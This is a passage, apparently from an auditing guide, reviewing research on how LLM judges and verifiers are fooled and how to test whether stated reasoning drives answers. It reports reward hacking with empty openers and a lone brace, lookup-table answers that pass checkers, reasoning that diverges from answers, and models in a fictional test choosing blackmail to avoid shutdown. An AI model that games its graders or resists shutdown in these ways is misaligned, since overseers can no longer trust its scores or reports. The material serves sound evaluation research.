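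### Passing with an opening phrase

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes false passes found by accident while training a model with reinforcement learning. A large judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer. During training, the responses shrank sharply, to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution", "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge consistently marked them correct.

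Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses to a range of judges, on five sets of questions. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The other six were the three openers and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of them answers a question, so every pass is a false positive. The table gives the false positive rates for "Thought process:" on four of the sets. The multi-subject set has factual and commonsense questions, and the other three have maths problems of increasing difficulty.

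| Judge | Multi-subject | GSM8K | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| o1 | 3.4% | 34.0% | 10.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |

Claude 4 Sonnet almost never accepted the phrase as correct on the multi-subject questions, but it did so about a third of the time on the AIME problems. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. A test on one kind of question is therefore little guide to performance on another, and an auditor should draw the questions from the setting where the checker will work. The response that most often fooled the checker also varied. On MATH, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single blank space 57.7% of the time.

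A judge can agree closely with human graders on ordinary answers and still pass empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B's chance-corrected agreement with human graders was 0.88, yet it passed the ten empty responses 66.8% of the time on average. The comparison with human graders used real attempts at the questions, so it didn't test how the judge would grade a response that attempted nothing.

### Newer judges and newer strings

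These judges date from 2024 and 2025. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested two open judges released in 2026 on 471 maths problems, using 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B passed the answer "Thought process:" on 3.2% of the problems and a lone opening brace, "{", on 84.7%. Qwen3.8-27B passed "Thought process:" on 1.5% and never passed the brace, so the 95% upper bound on its pass rate for the brace is about 0.6% on similar problems.

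The newer judges do much better on the published phrase that fooled the older ones, but one of them has a serious weakness that an auditor would have missed by retesting only that phrase. Both newer judges are open models, so the results don't show how the closed judges of 2026 would do.

If developers will use the judge in training, they also need to know how often the model produces each bad answer. Lyu and colleagues multiply that rate by the judge's false positive rate on that answer and call the product exposure. With 256 responses per training step, a template that appears in 2% of responses and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.60). A template that passes 95% of the time but appears in only 0.1% of responses earns about one reward every four steps. The first template is the more urgent problem, even though the judge rejects it more often.

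To test this, they added the 14 patterns to a small model's training examples at different rates, then trained the model with GRPO against seven judges. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model learned to exploit at least one pattern. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which also had the highest false positive rate in only six of them. All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where a false pass is often the only reward in its group and therefore gets a large advantage.

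Accuracy was again a poor guide to whether a judge could be exploited. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, had higher accuracy than the original (97.9% against 93.3%) but accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Models trained on hard problems against these judges exploited the fine-tuned one in all three runs and the original in one.

The experiment is better evidence of the order in which a model finds flaws than of how likely it is to find any. Before the researchers added the patterns, the model produced them in 19 of 174,760 responses, and in the three comparison runs without added patterns it exploited no flaws within 300 steps. Low exposure at the start isn't a guarantee either, because a judge's error rate can grow during training.

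### Repairing the judge

After the collapsed run, Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by training new judges. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually described the plan without carrying out any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as failures, checked that none matched the ten test responses, and added them to the original set to fine-tune two Qwen2.5 models.

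The smaller new judge, with 7 billion parameters, passed the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so it hadn't become robust by rejecting good answers. Much of the improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The same base model passed 12.6% of the empty responses before that training and 1.1% after training on the original 160,000 examples alone. Adding the truncated answers helped most in the worst case, lowering the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

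A developer could make similar examples for the four-field form by keeping only the headings and the first few words under each. These examples would probably teach a judge to reject unfinished answers. They would be less help in catching a complete but false counterargument, because the fragments in this experiment contained no false reasoning.

Simpler repairs were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter model from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt lowered the larger model's rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-domain reasoning questions. For the four-field form, omitting the question would also prevent the judge from checking whether a field is relevant.

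Blocking one known trick may only lead the model to another. In two of their runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the first pattern the model had exploited. The model began to exploit another pattern, and the rule delayed this by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

Automated essay scoring is an older example. In 2014, Les Perelman, who had run a writing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the Babel generator with students. The program turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial scoring programs gave some of these essays high marks. One was e-rater, from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions exam. ETS replied that a human reader also scores GRE essays, and its researchers later developed a filter to detect Babel's output.

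The first reply is a reasonable defence of the exam, because a human reader would notice that an essay makes no sense. It doesn't defend the program's score when no human reads the essay, as is usual in a large format audit. The filter is useful against one generator, but someone could write another. Both replies are worth copying in a format audit. People should read a sample of the passing answers and add any new tricks they find to the test set.

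### Reversed claims, wrong facts and missing steps

Judges have a harder task when an answer contains real sentences, some of them wrong. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) damaged answers by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. They then rescored the answers with the rubrics of HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. The purpose here is to see whether the score falls when it should, though designers can also use similar edits to find out what a reward encourages.

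Scores fell sharply when the researchers reversed sentences. Adding irrelevant text had much less effect, and they often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter. This is unsurprising for rubrics that mostly reward an answer for containing certain content, because padding doesn't remove that content. An auditor who cares about padding therefore needs a separate criterion for it, or at least a limit on length.

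A weaker judge can give the same verdict even when the answer or the criterion is reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 493 HealthBench criteria and had a model write one response that met each criterion and one that violated it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of the pairs. When they kept the answers the same and reversed the criteria, it changed its verdict even less often, in 16.8% and 32.2% of cases for answers from two different models. Some of the pairs may have been faulty, and the judge is small and old. The second experiment is still a useful addition to an audit, because a judge that passes the same answer for "states a counterargument" and "does not state a counterargument" isn't basing its verdict on the criterion.

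Farrow and colleagues found that rubrics often miss a false statement when only one fact in an answer is wrong, although Sharma and colleagues' results might suggest that good rubrics catch such statements. Farrow and colleagues took medical answers from OpenAI's o3 and had another model insert one error, such as a wrong dose, and leave the rest unchanged. They scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three medical benchmarks they tried, the most common result was a tie.

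The summary score is the share of pairs in which the original answer scores higher, counting each tie as half. A perfect rubric would get 1, and one that didn't distinguish between the versions would get 0.5. HealthBench scored highest of the three, at 0.599. Ties were still the most common result when two stronger graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, marked 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs.

The rubrics missed these errors largely because no criterion mentioned the changed fact. Errors in doses and numerical thresholds were among the hardest to catch, although the clinical reviewers agreed that they mattered. In a separate experiment with very specific rubrics, removing the fact-checking criteria raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39% on the hardest cases. For the four-field form, a judge with the criterion "gives relevant evidence" could easily pass "90 of 600 is 12%". A criterion that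 gives the correct figure, 15%, would catch the error, but the auditor has to write one for every question.

Judges also have trouble detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the steps from the middle part of 450 maths solutions and asked three judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the average score was still around 3. Some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary, and GPT-4.1, one of the judges, also set the reference scores, though it could see the deleted steps when it did so. Even so, a judge that gives 3 out of 4 to a solution missing most of its middle steps can't reliably confirm that a required step is present. Naming the step in the criterion, as in "calculates the percentage for each month", gives the judge something more definite to look for.

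### Reasoning that persuades the judge

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether judges with no reference answer do better when they can see how the model reached its answer. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Each judge marked the answers once on their own and once with the model's reasoning attached. The rates in the table are calculated from the published figures.

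| Judge | Wrong answers passed: answer only → with reasoning | Correct answers failed: answer only → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The reasoning badly misled the weakest judge. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject most of the wrong answers, but Sonnet also rejected nearly half of the correct ones. When the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers. So a judge that handles a weak model's reasoning well may still accept wrong answers when a stronger model supplies the reasoning.

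Tu and colleagues then inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, which made it less fluent without making it false. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and false statements increased rejections further. The judges were therefore responding partly to how smoothly the text read.

Their results on GSM8K also show why a test set needs plenty of answers that should fail. Qwen3-8B got 94% of those problems right. When the same model acted as judge and saw the reasoning, its verdicts were correct 94.6% of the time, up from 75.2% without the reasoning. But it passed 99% of all answers, including about 87% of the wrong ones. Because so few answers in the set were wrong, a judge could score well by passing almost everything.

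An agent's account of its own work can mislead judges, so an auditor needs to check the claims in it against outside evidence. Farrow and colleagues automated this check and tried it on 380 pairs of medical answers that the rubric had scored as ties. A program split each answer into claims, searched for evidence on each one, and checked whether the evidence supported it. It picked out the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors that the rubric had missed. However, it also found unsupported claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were real mistakes. The appointment question is easier to check, because a program can recalculate both percentages from the clinic's records.

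## Testing whether the labelled reasoning affects the answer

A program can confirm that both percentages in the clinic answer are right, but the model may have reached the answer "no" before writing them. An auditor can support the last of the five claims, that the content helped produce the answer, only by changing something and checking whether the answer changes too.

Most methods for testing whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer derive from the work of two groups of researchers in 2023. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes the work of Turpin and colleagues, who made option (a) the correct answer in every one of a set of multiple-choice examples. Models then often wrote reasoning that justified wrong answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or added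 a mistake to it, and measured how often the final answer changed.

Before running such a test, the auditor should check whether the fields come before or after the answer. A language model writes from start to finish, so a field can influence only the text after it. If the fields follow the answer, they can't have affected it and no experiment is necessary. If the model reasons in free text first and a second call sorts the result into fields, the auditor should edit the free text.

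### Corrupting or deleting a field

For the clinic question, the auditor would take four steps:

1. Save the model's four fields and its answer.
2. Change the Evidence field so that it implies the opposite answer, for example to "120 of 800 is 15%, and 60 of 600 is 10%".
3. Give the model the question and the edited form, and have it write the answer again.
4. Record whether the new answer is the one that the edited field implies, here "yes, it fell".

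Deleting the reasoning field is simpler than changing its content, but less informative. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses both kinds of edit on samples of 50 correct answers. It either replaces the reasoning with an ellipsis, to test whether the model needed any written reasoning, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer, to test whether the content mattered.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a format audit. It uses four tasks in which a fixed rule turns a filled-in structure into a decision, so each edit to the structure implies one correct new decision. In one task, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a true-or-false rubric, then adds up the points. If the researchers change an entry from true to false, the total should fall by that entry's weight. The table gives averages over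 twelve open models, calculated from the published figures.

| Task | Structure the model fills in | Decision follows from it | Still follows after an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading a chemistry answer | True-or-false rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Fact-checking a claim | Answers to sub-questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking a statement against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Step-by-step trace | 46% | 23% |

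The last column counts only cases that were also consistent before the edit. On the fact-checking task, about a third of the decisions that had matched the model's own checklist stopped matching once someone edited the checklist. An auditor who checked only whether the answer matched the original checklist would have missed this.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on the programming task, falling from 74% to 16%. It could probably work out the output from the program itself without much help from the trace. On the chemistry task, where the score comes from the rubric, it fell only from 83% to 70%.

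Some of the failures were arithmetic errors. When Somov and colleagues let eight of the models pass the structure to a program that computed the decision, the gap fell below three points in most cases. This control makes the task much easier, because the model only has to copy the edited structure. It also suggests a better design, in which a program compares the two percentages in the Evidence field and writes the answer, so that the field determines the answer by construction. Telling the model to trust the edited structure was less reliable. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest such instruction raised consistency from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but lowered it from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

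The models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. So a clinic manager who corrects a wrong figure in the form can't assume the model will revise its conclusion.

### Why an answer may stay the same

An unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignored the field, because the model may have noticed the error and corrected it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning of nine open models on problems that all of them had solved. They used seven kinds of edit, including wrong steps, invented facts and unrelated text from Wikipedia, at five points in the reasoning, and sampled eight continuations each time. The models usually still reached the correct answer. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "wait", and some edits more than tripled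 the length of the reasoning. An auditor who lets the model continue reasoning after the edit should record what it writes next, because a correction such as "that should be 15%" shows that the model read the field.

Handwritten edits can also understate a field's influence. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Inserting handwritten sentences of doubt or ethical concern had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Resampling until the model wrote such a sentence itself had a much larger effect, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped completely. For the four-field form, the auditor could regenerate the Evidence field many times and use the versions in which the model miscalculates a percentage on its own.

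Another problem with deletion is that the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues resampled until an idea stayed out of the whole text before measuring its effect. Sentences about self-preservation, such as one saying that the model's survival came first, sounded most like a motive, but they disappeared after about one to four attempts and hardly affected the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and affected it more.

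The model can also get the same information from the question. An auditor can test for this by corrupting the question and leaving the reasoning correct. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this with a model that controls a robot. The robot succeeded 11.5% of the time when the model was given a corrupted instruction and reasoning generated from it. Supplying the correct reasoning with the same corrupted instruction raised this to 59.3%, so the reasoning influenced the robot's actions. For the clinic, the auditor would change the figures in the question, keep the original Evidence field, and see which one the answer matches.

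### Twelve changed answers out of 200

Suppose an auditor corrupts the Evidence field in 200 four-field answers, each to a different yes-or-no question, and the final answer changes in 12. That is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 10%. To interpret this figure, the auditor needs to know how often the answer changes without any edit, since a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt.

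As a control, the model gets the same 200 forms unedited, with the same settings, and writes each answer again. If 10 answers change in the control, compared with 12 after the edit, the difference is only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. If only one changes, the difference is 5.5 points. If that answer also changed after the edit, then 11 answers changed only after the edit and none changed only in the control. If the edit made no difference, each of those 11 would be equally likely to change only after the edit or only in the control, and the chance of all 11 changing in the same run would be 2 × 0.5¹¹, or about 0.001.

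A second control is to reword the Evidence field without changing its meaning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy in the experiments by von Recum and colleagues, so unfamiliar wording might have caused some of the 12 changes. Turning sampling off removes most of the random variation, but it can hide a real effect. If corrupting the field lowered the probability of "no" from 95% to 60%, the most likely answer would still be "no". Comparing the share of "no" answers in ten samples from each version of the form would reveal the drop.

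If both controls show almost no changes, the auditor can conclude that this edit affected about one answer in twenty. The other 188 answers don't show that the model ignored the Evidence field, because it could have reached the same answers from other text. In the clinic example, the question gives the four figures, and the Counterargument field says that missed appointments and bookings both fell by a quarter, which is enough to reach "no". The auditor could remove the figures from the question, blank the other fields, and repeat the test. If 150 answers then changed, that would show the model can use the Evidence field, although it may not have needed it in the first test.

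The 12 answers that changed weren't necessarily better reasoned, because the model may have copied a false figure that it should have checked against the question. The result also doesn't show whether the Counterargument field mattered. It doesn't support a vendor's claim that the stated evidence generally produced the answers, or an auditor's claim that the evidence had no effect.

### Cutting the reasoning short

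Truncation doesn't require anyone to write a false step. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used it to detect models that exploit a loophole while writing reasoning that looks normal. A model that already has the answer needs little of its written reasoning to score well. Their method, TRACE, has four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, measured as a percentage of its length.
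2. At each cut, close the reasoning section and force the model to answer.
3. Score the answers with the reward used in training. For maths problems, the researchers averaged five samples per cut.
4. Plot the average score against the share of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

The table gives two invented examples.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
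|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs its reasoning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Has the answer early | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

The researchers flagged a response if its area exceeded the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. To test the method, they trained Qwen2.5 models on maths and programming tasks with planted loopholes. In one maths version, the prompt gave the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. They identified true cases of cheating by planting a wrong answer in the prompt or removing the loophole from the checker, then seeing whether the response still succeeded.

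The TRACE paper compares its method with larger models that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. It uses F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are actually cheating with the share of cheating responses caught, and have a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model with answers planted in the prompts, TRACE scored close to 1.0 on maths, while the larger models levelled off near 0.7. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger models less than 0.1. In one response, the model's written reasoning first reached a different number and then "corrected" it to the planted one. When forced to answer early, the model gave the planted number almost from the start.

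A high area can have causes other than a loophole. A capable model may solve an easy problem without writing anything down and then explain it at length. Wang and colleagues also saw models rely less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions and other tasks with few possible answers, where guessing often works. On a yes-or-no question like the clinic's, a model that guesses at random until its last step would be right half the time at every earlier cut, which would give it an area of 0.56. The auditor should therefore compare questions with the same number of possible answers, and preferably use questions that the model can't answer without working through them.

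In the four-field form, the natural places to cut off the reasoning are before the first field and after each one. If the model answers "no" just as reliably before writing any fields, the fields weren't necessary for that answer. The method requires access to the reasoning and the ability to force an early answer, which many vendors of closed models don't allow. An outside auditor may also lack the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, and in that case would have to set the threshold using questions known to have no loophole.

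### Restating the problem

A third kind of test changes the problem's surface but not the reasoning. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) applies it to logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and shows which trains go east. The model must find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car", and write it as a short logic program. Because many different programs can express the same rule, the checker tests only whether the program labels the given trains correctly.

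Some models listed the answers instead of writing a rule, as in "eastbound(train0). eastbound(train1).", and so on up to train9. GPT-5 produced a less obvious version in the form of a rule, but its conditions named individual cars. Both versions passed the checker, although the task asked for the underlying pattern.

To detect the lists, the researchers renamed every train and car, kept the colours and other properties, and ran the same program again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list that mentions "train0" fails. The test scores the same output twice, so random variation between samples can't affect the result. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, 250 of them in the hardest group. The last column is calculated from rounded accuracy figures.

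| Model | Passes exposed by renaming | Share of passes on the hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 83 | 35% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 368 | 96% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0% |

The original checker passed GPT-5 Nano on about three quarters of the hardest puzzles, but the model had found a real rule for about 3%. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort increased the number of passes exposed as lacking a real rule, from none at low effort to 32 at medium and 83 at high, although its real accuracy also rose.

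None of the models that the researchers class as trained without automatically checked rewards wrote such lists. However, the researchers only presume this classification for the OpenAI models, and two OLMo-3 models trained with such rewards wrote none either. A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as the reward and one with the renaming test. The two scores separated around step 250 in the first copy and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale, but they stayed together in the second. All the puzzles are of one type, so the rates may be very different on other types of problem.

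An auditor could restate the clinic question with different months and with phone calls instead of text reminders. The answer should remain "no". Changing the May figure to 60 missed appointments out of 600 should change the answer to "yes". Because the model answers again, this test needs the same resampling control as the corruption test. A model that passes has handled the structure of the problem, but it could have done so without using the fields.

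### Correct reasoning beside a wrong answer

An auditor can restate a multiple-choice question by moving the options. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned grade-school maths problems into four-option questions and trained ten models with GRPO on a version in which option A was always correct. The reward covered the tags and the chosen letter but not the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled.

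Several models had learned to choose A. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 82% after training on shuffled options and 31% after training on questions where A was always correct. But some models still worked out the right number before choosing the wrong letter. In a question about juice box prices, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated the difference as $2, which was option D, but answered A.

The researchers call this reasoning-answer decoupling and measured it in two ways. A program checked for responses where the last number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of test problems with decoupling after each kind of training.

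| Model | Program: shuffled → always A | Judge: shuffled → always A |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 29.1% |

The two measures differ by more than a factor of three for the 3-billion-parameter model, so the exact rate is uncertain. The program misses cases where the reasoning ends with some other number, while the judge flagged decoupling in about a fifth of the smallest Qwen model's answers even after training on shuffled options. Both measures rose sharply in the susceptible models, but the largest Qwen model was barely affected.

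Comparing the conclusion of the reasoning with the final answer takes little effort, and every format audit should include it. It reveals a problem only when the two disagree. A model that always chose A looked consistent when A happened to be correct, whatever it had calculated. The comparison would also miss the behaviour that Turpin and colleagues found, in which models adapted their reasoning to fit the biased answer.

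Reordering the answer options catches more cases where the written reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues gave the models a choice between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After training in which A was always correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of samples when it was option A and never when it was option B, so it was following the option's position regardless of the reasons it wrote.

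### Follow-up questions and guessed answers

An auditor can also ask a follow-up question that can be answered only by using the stated reasoning. For the clinic, the auditor might ask whether the conclusion still holds if May had 500 bookings, with the same 90 missed. The share of missed bookings in May would then be 18%, so the share rose. But a model that originally guessed could do the division for the first time when answering the follow-up. The auditor can prevent this by removing the original figures and leaving only the completed form visible. A form that records 120 missed of 800 and 90 of 600 has enough information to compare the months, but one that says only "I reviewed all the relevant figures carefully" does not. This test shows whether the form contains usable reasoning, though not whether that reasoning produced the original answer.

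The auditor can get closer to the cause by removing the fact the model gave as its reason and asking the original question again. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) applies this to choices between options with several attributes, either removing the evidence for an attribute or making the options equal on it. In 314 cases, the attribute a model named as decisive differed from the one its pattern of choices pointed to. Changing the attribute inferred from its choices altered the choice more often than changing the one it named.

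Follow-ups are especially useful for answers found by guessing and checking. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions that eleven models gave to hard problems in maths, physics and chemistry. It uses "solution hacking" to mean reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step the problem was meant to test, such as trying numbers until one fits, generalising from a few cases, or recalling a formula that the model should have derived.

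A panel of judging models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Of the eleven models, GPT-4.1 had the highest share of its correct answers flagged, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

These rates are uncertain. On 300 solutions labelled by experts with doctorates, the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions. At those error rates, the panel undercounts shortcuts only if their true share is above about 30%. Below that, false flags outnumber misses, so the rates would be overestimates, not the lower bounds that Ren and colleagues conclude they are. The false-flag rate must be lower on easy problems, where the panel flagged almost nothing, but the panel's error rate for each model is unknown.

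The researchers also tried instructions that discouraged shortcuts and let a model say that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. Across three strong models, the strictest version reduced the share of answers flagged as shortcuts from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and unflagged fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel considered shortcuts, but the models also produced fewer legitimate solutions.

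A corruption test wouldn't catch a model that finds its answer by trying candidates, because changing the record of its search may well change the answer. The written work would then have influenced the answer without being the reasoning that the problem was meant to test. A useful follow-up is to ask the model why no other candidate would fit.

A model can sometimes justify its answer without using the expected method. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model estimated their size, tried nearby primes and found a match. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves the answer. Whether the response counts as a failure depends on whether the auditor wanted the right primes or a particular method of finding them.

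### The case for reasoning written afterwards

The prime example supports a general objection to all these tests. A mathematician may guess a theorem first and prove it later, which doesn't make the proof any worse. Similarly, a clinic manager can check that 120 of 800 and 90 of 600 are both 15%, whether or not the model used those figures to reach "no". If the form exists so that a reader can verify the answer, it doesn't matter whether the stated reasoning produced that answer.

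This is right for claims about the text itself. The output can parse, have relevant content in its fields, and give correct evidence that supports the conclusion, even if the model wrote all of it after choosing its answer. The corruption test does not replace checking these claims. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) points out that a corrupted explanation can leave a correct answer unchanged and still make the whole output unsupported. In the example of 200 answers, an auditor checking correctness should fail all the corrupted forms, including those with the right final answer.

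Readers may also notice when a model has forced its reasoning towards an answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), a model had to imitate a student's error by writing reasoning that ended in a given wrong answer. It often solved the problem correctly and then added an unjustified step. In one case it reached 18 and then arbitrarily changed the calculation to get 36.

A mistake in the reasoning doesn't always undermine the conclusion. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 correct answers with an error somewhere in the reasoning, and finds that the supporting argument substantively fails in only two. In the others, the model repaired the error or abandoned the attempt containing it, or the error was in a side remark or a calculation that didn't affect the conclusion. An auditor checking whether the reasoning supports the answer should therefore ask whether the conclusion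 depends on the faulty step. The reader also has to check this, because fluent reasoning can persuade a judge to accept a wrong answer, as the previous section showed.

The objection is weaker when the reasoning is selective. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They collected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted increasingly long portions of each into a prompt without the hint. The longer the portion, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hinted model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often. A reader looking for a single false step may not find one, because the bias is in which facts the model recalls and how rarely it reconsiders.

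Checking that a model's stated reasons are true doesn't establish why it decided as it did. In one experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for names that suggested a gender and ethnicity. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and the name affected which considerations the model raised. A recruiter could confirm that a candidate's last job was more senior and find nothing wrong, even if the model raised that point more often for one group than another. To rule this out, an auditor has to change the name and compare the decisions.

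## Monitoring a model that is trained against the rubric

While a model trains against a rubric, its score can rise because its answers are improving or because it is gaming the judge. To tell which, the developer needs a second measurement that doesn't affect the reward, repeated throughout training.

### A training judge and a reference panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medical and science questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric, and kept another 1,391 medical and 2,201 science prompts for testing. They trained the model twice in each subject, changing only the training judge.

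The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and its verdicts never affected the reward. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared possible training judges with the panel's majority vote on 1,000 prompts per subject, then chose one weak judge and one strong one.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel: medicine, science | Wrong passes: medicine, science |
|---|---|---|
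| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 82.9%, 75.8% | 10.3%, 19.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92.1%, 92.1% | 4.8%, 5.5% |

The wrong passes are shares of all verdicts, so the false positive rates are higher.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel isn't ground truth. Against about 3,200 human expert verdicts per subject, its members had average F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The strong judge thus agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong.

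### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the model answered the same 300 test prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues call a criterion newly credited if the training judge passes it at this checkpoint but failed it at the last one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that every panel member rejects:

E(t) = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

Here w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited at checkpoint t and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all criteria of all test prompts.

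Suppose the training judge newly credits 100 criteria of equal weight. The panel unanimously accepts 45, unanimously rejects 40 and disagrees about 15, so the exploitation rate is 40/100, or 40%. The measure is conservative because the 15 disputed credits don't count as false. If the 40 rejected criteria had a weight of 1 and the other 60 a weight of 2, the rate would be 40/(40 + 120), or 25%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
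|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

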